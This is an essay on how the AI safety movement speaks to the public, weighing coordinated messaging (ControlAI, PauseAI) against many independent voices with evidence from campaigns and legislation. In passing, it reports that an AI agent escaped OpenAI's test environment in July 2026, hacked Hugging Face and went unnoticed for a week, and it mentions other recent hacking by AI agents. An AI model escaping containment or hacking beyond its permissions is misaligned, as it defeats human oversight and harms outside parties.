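# One message or many voices: how the AI safety movement speaks to the public

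## What is the choice between one message and many voices?

The AI safety movement is a loose set of people and organisations trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. It ranges from policy institutes in Washington to groups that protest outside company offices. Many members are mainly worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and most want governments to slow or regulate work on the most capable systems. For years they made that case mostly to officials, engineers and donors. Since 2023, and on a much larger scale since 2025, they have been making it to the public, and they disagree about how to do so.

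A funder can pay a few professional organisations to test a message, polish it and repeat it everywhere. The same money could instead go to dozens of YouTubers, local organisers and small protest groups, each of whom will put the case differently and some of whom will put it badly. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, took the first approach in February 2026, when it put an initial six- to seven-figure sum into each of several US states for a campaign called Protect What's Human. PauseAI, a volunteer network with a presence in more than 15 countries, reports running on about $600,000 in total since 2023, an amount the institute's initial spending in a single state could match.

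There is some evidence of how much reach each kind of spending buys. The videos that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, put on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One video that it paid an established creator to make with it got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Views don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, but a difference of about 200 times is large enough to matter when deciding what to fund next.

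People who favour the first kind of spending usually want message discipline, meaning that everyone speaking for a cause keeps to agreed claims, wording and demands. The alternative is decentralised messaging, where many groups and individuals speak without central approval. Sponsored videos fit neither label well, because ControlAI funds them but the creators speak in their own voices, which suggests that "coordination" covers more than one decision.

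### Four decisions inside one word

The choice between one message and many voices involves at least four decisions: who speaks, which frames to use, what to ask for, and which tactics to allow. Organisers can tightly control any of these without controlling the others.

Part of the choice is who speaks to each audience. In early 2026 staff of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, helped to set up Humans First as a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. They brought in Amy Kremer, an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, to lead the right wing. As Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* recounts, the founders wanted somebody who could reach conservatives, and by April the group had rebranded as a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as chair. She said this was because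 the two sides talk to their bases differently and people in a movement have to trust whoever leads it.

A frame is the angle from which a speaker presents the issue, such as jobs, children, corporate power or extinction. Team Human, a campaign of online creators whose petition CAIS delivers to lawmakers, leaves the choice of frame almost entirely to each creator. In its *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, one creator signs to protect the environment, another to fight misinformation, and a third because AI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and hacked a company. They all sign the same call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The creators claim more than 300 million subscribers in total, which presumably counts many viewers several times.

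An ask is the specific thing a campaign wants a decision-maker to do, and these groups' asks differ more than their slogans suggest. Stop AI demands that governments permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could match people at most intellectual work. PauseAI wants a pause that could end once developers prove their systems safe. For a London march in February 2026, PauseAI also asked the heads of the top three AI companies to take a smaller first step by saying publicly that they would pause if everyone else did too. Stop the AI Race, a protest group in San Francisco, has asked nearly the same of the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race are separate organisations, so groups evidently don't need central leadership to share an ask.

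The groups also differ in tactics. Campaigners distinguish an inside game of influence through officials, experts and company staff from an outside game of protests, elections and other public pressure. ControlAI mostly plays the inside game and holds no demonstrations, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025). PauseAI holds demonstrations but forbids its members to break the law. PauseAI says that two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, started Stop AI because its leadership refused to let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI has since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. It is the closest the movement has to a radical flank, the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its moderate groups.

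Four campaigns, set side by side, show how differently organisers have combined these decisions.

| Campaign | Who speaks | Frames | Ask | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Tight: staff and the creators it pays | Tight: extinction | Tight: lawmakers sign its statement on extinction risk | Tight: no demonstrations |
| PauseAI US | Open to anyone who accepts the ask | Free, if bipartisan | Tight: a pause on AGI | Tight: lawful and nonviolent |
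| Team Human | Creators who join | Free | Tight: "slow down AI" | Fairly tight: a petition |
| Humans First's day of protest, July 2026 | Local groups that signed themselves up | Free | Loose | Rallies on one date |

The last row is looser than Humans First may have wanted. The group said in an early version of its data-centre site, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, that it opposed a national moratorium on data centres and supported each community's right to decide. But the people who marched under its banner in Kenilworth, New Jersey, wanted to stop data-centre development now.

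Stop AI's origin also shows a limit on the choice between one message and many voices. A group can discipline its staff, its members and anyone it pays, but not people who leave, and outsiders may not notice that they have left. So a funder decides which voices to strengthen but has much less control over which ones exist.

Letting advocates choose their own frames is largely a bet on salience, the attention that the public and politicians give an issue. The new American group Irreplaceable starts from anger that people already feel about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and their children. Its *Our Plan* aims to turn that anger into federal legislation by 2030, including a legal barrier against catastrophic AI. It is unclear whether people who join over electricity bills will fight for that barrier. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects movement capture, in which the concerns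 of new recruits displace the original aim. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that his group handles this by welcoming people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solution.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said in the same article that climate campaigners disagree about a great deal, but their mix of groups works because they share an overall goal of slowing and reversing global heating. She was unsure whether the groups worried about AI could ever agree on a shared goal of their own. Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses and neighbours fighting a data centre don't obviously want the same thing as researchers who fear extinction.

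### From experts to the public

The choice between one message and many voices hardly mattered until 2023, because advocates worked almost entirely as insiders, taking safety research jobs at the leading AI companies, advising governments and writing for think tanks. Transformer lists some respectable results: President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

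The movement first appealed to a wider audience through statements signed by eminent people. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on more powerful systems. Kahn (2023) reported the signatures on its release in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. CAIS followed in May with a short statement on extinction risk, backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. That month Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

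Protests at the first AI Safety Summit and at OpenAI's headquarters came within a year, but crowds stayed small. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, attributed this to temperament, saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In June 2025, Social Change Lab's analysis in Waging Nonviolence (2025) still described resistance to AI as "disparate and localized", aimed at particular harms and without a common call to action.

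The movement turned to the public that autumn. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that made the extinction argument to lay readers. Activists in several countries went on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Their opponents were organising too. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, had launched in August with more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates.

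However, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to the march on Washington that accompanied the book, fewer than were already in the AI safety field.

Campaigns about AI drew more people in 2026, mostly through opposition to data centres. In March, faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations met in New Orleans and ratified a joint statement of principles, which Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute. In June, Humans First called a national day of protest against the "unchecked expansion" of data centres. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported at least 13 planned rallies in five states, and The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* reported more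 than ten times as many after the event. By October, creators were recruiting for Team Human and Irreplaceable was leading a national walkout, which KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered in San Francisco.

Protests against the AI race itself are still small by comparison. The novelist Robin Sloan, who watched Stop the AI Race march through San Francisco in July, put the crowd in the "low hundreds". *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people at the September rally. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi, who organises the marches, quotes an estimate that about half the participants come from AI safety circles and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups".

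### Who is who in December 2026

- CAIS does technical and policy research and has a lobbying arm. Through Team Human it now gathers signatures for an international slowdown.
- MIRI began as a technical research institute. Its leaders now argue in public for an international halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and Soares has spoken at Stop the AI Race's protests.
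- The Future of Life Institute, author of the 2023 pause letter, pays for state campaigns for AI regulation and helped to assemble the New Orleans coalition.
- ControlAI lobbies lawmakers and buys advertising and videos. Transformer called it the most professionalised of the activist groups, and its best-known result is a statement on extinction risk with signatures from both houses of the British Parliament.
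- PauseAI coordinates national groups that want PauseAI's stated goal, a pause on the most capable AI until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control.
- PauseAI US, a separate organisation under Elmore, also asks for a pause and puts particular weight on keeping the issue bipartisan.
- Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI and the closure of OpenAI, and uses civil disobedience. It was still answering press questions in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported its condemnation of an attack on Altman.
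- Stop the AI Race, Trazzi's group, organises peaceful marches to get company heads to commit to a conditional pause.
- Humans First campaigns for local control over data centres. In October 2026 it added a national "America First" platform with export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.
- Irreplaceable asks for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown": public control over how AI gets used, a fair economy, and no systems that pose existential risks. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* shortens this to "Freeze AI Now" and names 18 partner groups, from National Nurses United to Stop the AI Race.

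New groups keep appearing. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026. The group hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election, and its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

Separate names do not always mean separate money. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, Fortune reports. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, where more than 50 organisations coordinate policy work and develop campaigns on tested messages. CAIS gave Humans First its starting loan, which the group had not repaid by August 2026, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. (Transformer has a stake here too: its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given CAIS more than $10 million.)

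Ties like these leave a group open to accusations of astroturfing, which means presenting a funded and organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Humans First already faces this accusation from critics who say it is aligned with the left. The accusation fits the national office better than Kenilworth. Residents there had been fighting their data centre at council meetings before Humans First joined them, and most of the marchers who spoke to Transformer knew little about the group except its name.

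## What is the case for one coordinated message?

People who want a few organisations to repeat one agreed message have four main reasons. They expect repetition to make the danger familiar, and they worry that mixing frames will weaken the message. They think legislators can act on one clear request, and that a narrow message is easier to keep accurate and nonpartisan. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

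### Why one message might work better

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, even if no one has given them a reason to believe it. Many people have barely heard of superintelligence, so campaigners could gain a lot just by making the idea familiar. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, describes his organisation's method as informing everyone who matters in a democracy and asking them to act, "systematically and repeatedly". His colleague Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says the aim is "common knowledge" of the risks, which goes further than familiarity. A politician who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet until she knows that her colleagues have heard the same argument and taken it seriously.

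However, the best-known experiments on competing frames give repetition little support. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, the political scientists Chong and Druckman (2007) asked adults and students for their views on local disputes, such as whether a city should limit its growth. Participants first read arguments, or frames, from one side, sometimes repeated, or from both sides. The researchers had already tested how strong people found each argument. Strong arguments moved opinion and weak ones mostly didn't, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people read it. Two strong arguments from opposite sides tended to pull people back towards the middle. Reading a weak argument next to a strong opposing one could push people further from the side the weak argument was meant to help.

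The experiments tested competition between opponents, though campaigners sometimes cite results like these as a reason for allies to stick to one frame. The cancelling effect suggests what happens when people hear both "AI could kill everyone" and "if we slow down, China wins". It doesn't show that warnings about extinction and complaints about electricity bills weaken each other when both support slower development. Allies' frames clash only if they imply contradictory things about the world, as when one speaker calls AI useless hype and the next calls it dangerously capable. The backfire result is a better argument for discipline. If an ally's bad argument can be worse than saying nothing, the movement should test its arguments and drop the weak ones, but it could still be left with several good frames.

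The case for a single ask is more practical. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht writes that a lobbyist backed by a movement has to promise politicians that its supporters will reward them at the next election if they do what he suggests. The more loosely the movement's anger is tied to a particular bill, the less believable that promise is, and the easier it is for politicians to satisfy the movement with some other AI law that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

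ControlAI's script for 5 Calls, a site that helps Americans phone their representatives, is the kind this reasoning recommends. In the script, *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, the caller asks their representative to cosponsor and support H.R. 9917, a bipartisan bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, report serious safety incidents, and submit systems for testing before release. The caller can then check whether the representative has cosponsored the bill.

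Short demands are harder to write into law than to state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, they define it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Reason is a libertarian magazine and would probably have disliked any version of the bill, but the slogan "Ban superintelligence" is short partly because it doesn't define where superintelligence begins.

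A narrow message also helps a group stay out of party politics. ControlAI describes its American work as "strictly non-partisan" and supports only policies that address the extinction risk, which it says rules out data-centre moratoriums and AI deregulation. Refusing both lets its staff approach any office in Congress. It also keeps them out of the fight over data centres, which drew the most protesters in 2026.

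A coordinated campaign that relies on a few facts can check all of them for accuracy. A one-page *Cheat Sheet* for volunteers who meet legislators lists a few figures to mention, including a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe", which it attributes to the chief executive of Anthropic. Facts still change as people pass them on. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer said that the same chief executive had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25% (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is a stronger claim than the one on the *Cheat Sheet*, because a catastrophe for civilisation needn't kill everybody.

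### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI is the best test of these ideas because it has kept closer to one message than any other group of its size. Miotti (2026) stated that message in Time, writing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now to prohibit superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

The statement that ControlAI takes to British politicians is milder. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk from AI a global priority. They agree that specialised AI is good for growth, science and medicine, but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". They call on the UK to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The governing Labour Party made that promise in its 2024 manifesto. A politician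 can sign the statement without personally predicting extinction.

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching British legislators in late 2024. Its staff email every legislator cold, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to sign. They then ask signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament. García Martínez briefed more than 70 legislators by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

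*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a comparison by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster. About three staff did the parliamentary work, and 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a briefing. That is a very high rate for a subject most of them had never considered, though legislators who accept a meeting about extinction are presumably more open to it than those who don't. ControlAI had met only about 160 legislators, so the rate also implies that more than a third of the 125 signed without a briefing.

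Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare the conflict of interest. ControlAI publishes the signatories' names, so the signatures are easy to check, but the comparison with other British campaigns needs more care.

| Campaign | Signatures | Time taken | What politicians signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | A statement on extinction risk and binding regulation |
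| Zero Hour (from 2020) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge (from 2011) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask (from 2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | A motion for a binding climate law |

ControlAI gathered signatures about twice as fast as Zero Hour, on a much stranger subject. However, 32 of its signatories sit in devolved legislatures that can't pass the law it wants, and about half of the others are in the Lords, so fewer than 50 are MPs. The People's Pledge got 87 MPs in less time, but it had a wealthy chairman, a friendly press and 61% of the public already behind it. lgonza rates signing ControlAI's statement as a high-commitment act. That seems too high, because the statement mostly asks the government to keep its word.

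Two campaigns in the table got what they asked for. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and Britain held one in 2016, though the campaign was only one of several pressures behind it. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got its binding climate law in 2008, after around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. Like ControlAI, the Big Ask had a single ask, but a huge number of people made it. The comparison therefore supports controlling what a campaign asks for more than controlling who speaks for it.

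ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. Its main campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, later put the total at more than 400 across the UK, the US, Canada and Germany, with over 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings followed. In the US, the organisation reports more than 100 briefings with members of Congress and their staff. Most of these must have been with staff, since lgonza counted only 18 members by May.

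ControlAI's requests vary more than its tone suggests. The British statement is about regulation. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada, legislators call for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. In March 2026, ControlAI advised on a British amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill, which would create criminal offences, restrict precursor technologies and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

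More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. That is about three-quarters of the number from Westminster who had signed the softer statement by May, so most of the coalition may have been willing to back a much stronger demand. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual backbenchers very rarely become law without government support.

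Ministers hear about AI mostly from the industry and its allies. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI that ministers held with them between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers and peers. Still, it has won over people who can start a debate, but not yet those who decide what the government will legislate.

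Supporters also do not always keep to the message after signing ControlAI's statement. One supporter, writing in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), repeated a sentence of it word for word. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, has gone beyond it. Interviewed by Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, she defined success as recognition that superintelligence is a security threat, together with "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". Nothing in ControlAI's statement implies that investment, and some of the campaign's supporters probably wonder whether a national AI build-up would make the race worse.

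### What expert-led advocacy won and lost

ControlAI is new, but small professional groups have been trying to persuade officials for much longer, and some of their results are old enough to judge.

President Biden's executive order, the most prominent of them, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump canceled it with a signature on his first day back in office in January 2025.

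The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has survived a change of government. Pinsent Masons says disclosures by the institute and AI companies prompted financial regulators in 2026 to warn about the newest models. But the institute can't compel a company to do anything, which is why the supporter in LabourList wanted to make it the regulator.

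Despite the delays, EU officials are enforcing parts of the AI Act. The trade outlet Forkast reports that they have used Article 91 to demand information from more than 30 AI companies.

California is the most instructive case because the same people lost there and later won. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 with the support of several AI safety groups. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, pay for outside audits, protect whistleblowers and keep the ability to shut a model down. Supporters considered these requirements moderate, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models by their size instead of by how dangerous their use was.

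Some campaigners concluded that moderation achieves nothing. If companies will fight a bill this mild, they reasoned, advocates might as well ask for a pause and try to shift what counts as reasonable. But Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, kept the whistleblower protections, and required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it that September.

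Other states have passed comparable laws. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI described recent hacking by AI agents as a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly. Laws like these are harder to undo than an executive order, but Congress could still override them. The Senate voted down one attempt in July 2025. By November, members of Congress were considering another, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025).

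So the wins that have lasted are the ones that can't be undone without passing a law or closing an agency, and most of them are modest. SB 53, for example, requires a company to publish a safety plan, but the company writes the plan itself. It's also debatable how much message discipline contributed to this record. The advocates behind it rarely tried to get one sentence repeated in public. They were few, they knew the officials, and they could drop a failed demand without first persuading 50,000 members.

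### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht's argument, published in September 2025 before most of the broad campaigns existed, starts from that freedom to drop a demand. He thinks people join movements for vague ideas and specific demands, and judge success by whether the demands are met, so a leader who changes them looks like a traitor. But useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold of 10^25 training operations, would already be defending something unworkable. The campaign for Britain to leave the EU held together a very mixed crowd because it had one huge demand that stayed the same. AI safety's achievable demands, such as transparency rules, are too small to draw large crowds.

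The California bills fit this account well. It's hard to imagine a mass movement that marched for audits in 2024 accepting SB 53 a year later. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter also fits, since the threshold it set, GPT-4, was out of date within months. But campaigners can ask for an outcome instead of a technical limit. "Don't build superintelligence until it is safe" means roughly what it meant in 2023. Experts can then change the details while the slogan stays the same, much as ControlAI went from regulation to shutdown powers to a ban while it kept warning about extinction. This answers Leicht on what slogan a movement should use. He would still be right that somebody eventually has to turn the slogan into a definition, and that the movement may not care which definition it gets.

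He also argues that supporters will be unable to tell whether they are winning. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits and still measure their progress by counting deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk that way. Some apparent victories might even be defeats, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

Events have weakened this point somewhat. In July 2026, an agent escaped OpenAI's test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI noticed. The public can see incidents like this, and campaigners can also count bills and inspections, as campaigners against nuclear weapons counted warheads. But none of these is a good measure of the risk itself. If reported incidents fell next year, the models might be safer, or companies might be disclosing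 less.

Leicht also worries that other causes will capture the movement. To grow, a movement has to draw on people's feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. These causes are close to AI safety and much easier to win support for, so he expects them to take over, particularly in the run-up to a populist presidential election in 2028. Message discipline would normally prevent this, but he doubts that it can work with a message as complicated as AI safety's.

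Campaigners can reply that the anger over data centres and jobs already existed and will find leaders with or without them. If the movement stayed away, it would keep its aim pure but leave someone else to lead the crowd. Campaigners can also require new members to agree with the ask, as PauseAI US does. And a campaign that avoids mass politics can still find other aims mixed in with its own, as Berger's enthusiasm for British AI investment shows. Even so, one peer with an extra goal is a smaller problem than a million members with extra goals, and the replies to Leicht on this point are weaker than those on changing asks.

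His last main argument concerns astroturfing. When 5,000 people phone about AI, a politician doesn't much care about those 5,000 votes. He treats the calls as a sample of what millions of others feel. If it comes out that a funder recruited the callers, the sample is worthless, and genuine callers lose credibility along with them. Leicht believes the public already supports AI regulation, so organising that support could waste something the cause has for free. (He also expects careless protesters to discredit the experts by association.)

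This argument counts at least as much against central coordination as against grassroots work. ControlAI's tools have helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives, and a congressional aide who opens the hundredth similar email can guess that an organisation was involved. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British constituents brought in only five to ten of the 125 signatories. A local group that existed before the funding arrived and makes the case in its own words is harder to dismiss. Publishing who pays for what would help both kinds of campaign.

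Leicht himself proposes narrow groups that can each credibly represent somebody: artists on copyright, unions on work, young people on the harms they face online. Such a group has less to capture because its members joined for one issue, and if it embarrasses itself, the AI safety organisations don't share the blame. His model is Encode, which young activists founded and which made progress by campaigning against child sexual abuse material.

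Federal law gives him some support. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included one enacted law in August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes. A bill about a problem with specific victims passed a Congress that has passed almost nothing else on AI. But the act does nothing about loss of control, and a movement made entirely of such groups could win often without addressing the risk its funders care about. Encode has worked on both, co-sponsoring SB 1047 and SB 53 as well, but it began with people who were already interested in AI policy as a whole, and an artists' union might not broaden its work that far.

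Leicht therefore only partly supports the case for one message. He would have a few experts who can change their minds design policy, but would have the public hear about AI from a range of groups with different goals.

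## What is the case for many independent voices?

People who want many voices argue that the public agrees with the movement but too few people are telling their representatives so, and that a few professional organisations can't do it for them. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated and 25% preferred minimal regulation. The share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Congress has still passed almost nothing. Leicht starts from similar polls and also thinks the public already supports AI regulation, but concludes that organising this support could spoil it.

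### Public support that politicians can't see

Holly Elmore, who now leads PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that people worried about AI were using only half of the available methods. Nearly all of them worked inside institutions, so officials who wanted to resist the industry lacked support from voters. She wrote that visible public support would let advocates compromise less and give companies a reason to welcome outside evaluators. She also expected public campaigning to be cheap, because protests and open letters take more effort than money. The people who are good at organising them mostly aren't the people doing technical research, and they don't need to draft laws, because they can explain what a law should achieve and leave the wording to specialists.

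In 2026, PauseAI made a similar argument from the lawmaker's side. It imagined a member of the European Parliament who gets an excellent briefing, believes most of it and does nothing, because acting would hurt her politically and no constituent has asked her to. At the group's Brussels conference that February, Saskia Bricmont, a real member of the Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. When an Australian volunteer first met with a politician's office, the staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, though surveys showed that about four-fifths of people were concerned about it.

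PauseAI borrows from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that a movement impresses politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, clumsy letters are not a great problem, because expert briefers make the argument and the letters show how many voters care. Tilly's list also includes unity, and PauseAI wants all these people to ask for a pause because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". Elmore chose the same demand for the same reason. Both argue for many speakers, but on what to demand they are closer to ControlAI than to Team Human.

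PauseAI's British volunteers can point to one success. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that more than 60 politicians signed the group's August 2025 open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about the company's failure to keep its safety commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to it. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The company may have planned to do this anyway, but several of the MPs who signed also spoke in a parliamentary debate that the group helped to organise.

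ControlAI's experience is less encouraging, since constituents' emails brought it very few of its signatories. PauseAI could reply that signing asks little of a politician, and that voters matter more when a politician has to take a risk. The best-known study of whether American policy follows public opinion gives a broader reason for doubt. It covered nearly 1,800 policy questions and found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay that argues for public pressure, acknowledges this result as evidence against its position. It replies that money wins while an issue stays technical and obscure, but loses much of its power once the issue starts deciding elections. The essay admits that gun control is a counterexample, since years of intense pressure produced little federal law, but argues that AI is different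 because it doesn't divide the parties in the same way.

So the answer depends on AI staying a bipartisan issue, and Elmore conceded in 2023 that campaigners could do little to guarantee this. She imagined Donald Trump adopting "Pause AI" as a slogan and his opponents immediately turning against it. She thought AI would become a party issue whether or not her side campaigned, and that the best protection was a coalition too varied to belong to either party.

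Another worry is that others will exploit the public's anger. A commenter on PauseAI's essay relayed the argument that AI companies could steer a popular movement towards rules that entrench the companies. Another commenter replied that this could happen to any attempt at regulation, including a quiet one. That is true, but the risk is probably larger for popular movements if Leicht is right that they struggle to drop a demand.

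### Do mixed coalitions win more often?

Political scientists have studied whether policymakers reward the kind of coalition that Elmore wanted. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined whether 122 lobbying coalitions with more or less varied members got the policies they wanted on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often than uniform ones on issues that were prominent among lobbyists, but were less successful on issues with little lobbying. Junk's explanation is that when many groups are lobbying, policymakers fear a backlash and look for signs of broad support, and coalition members have more reason to put up with each other. When few groups are lobbying, she argues, the members gain less from the effort of holding a diverse coalition together.

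AI regulation as a whole is now a crowded fight. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts 3,570 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. But many decisions inside an AI bill are obscure, such as which incidents a company must report and how soon. A nurses' union and a church probably add little to those decisions, and a few specialists who already agree may do better.

*Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examines American groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Dwidar used the comments they submitted on proposed federal rules between 2004 and 2014 to track which groups signed together and whether their advocacy for their most disadvantaged members had any influence. Working in a coalition made no difference by itself, but coalitions with more varied organisations and more money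 had more influence. Both studies report correlations, which could arise because proposals that are likely to win anyway attract a wider range of supporters.

They also provide little evidence on whether those supporters should use their own words. Many supporters can deliver one message, as when all the members of a coalition sign the same comment. According to Hardin, the organisations behind the New Orleans declaration wrote their common text over several workshops before they ratified it.

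A group with diverse allies can also lose the trust of its own side. Spitfire News criticised Humans First from the left because one of its organisers had praised an AI proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn. The outlet suspects that Blackburn wants to use her children's online safety bill to keep information about LGBTQ people from children. Alex McCoy, then head of the left wing of Humans First, told supporters that the fight against the AI industry had given him "weird bedfellows". Transformer reports that after the group became purely conservative, McCoy helped turn the left wing into a separate organisation and then departed. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had helped create the group, left because he disliked the split.

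### Side roads to extinction

McCoy makes a case for a broader base that doesn't depend on one organisation holding together. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he describes lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of the same problem: investors and executives are gathering enormous power, and nobody can hold them to account. People who protest about these symptoms may well accept the larger danger too. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he says, meaning the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He also thinks the movement can't match the industry's money without allies who bring power of their own.

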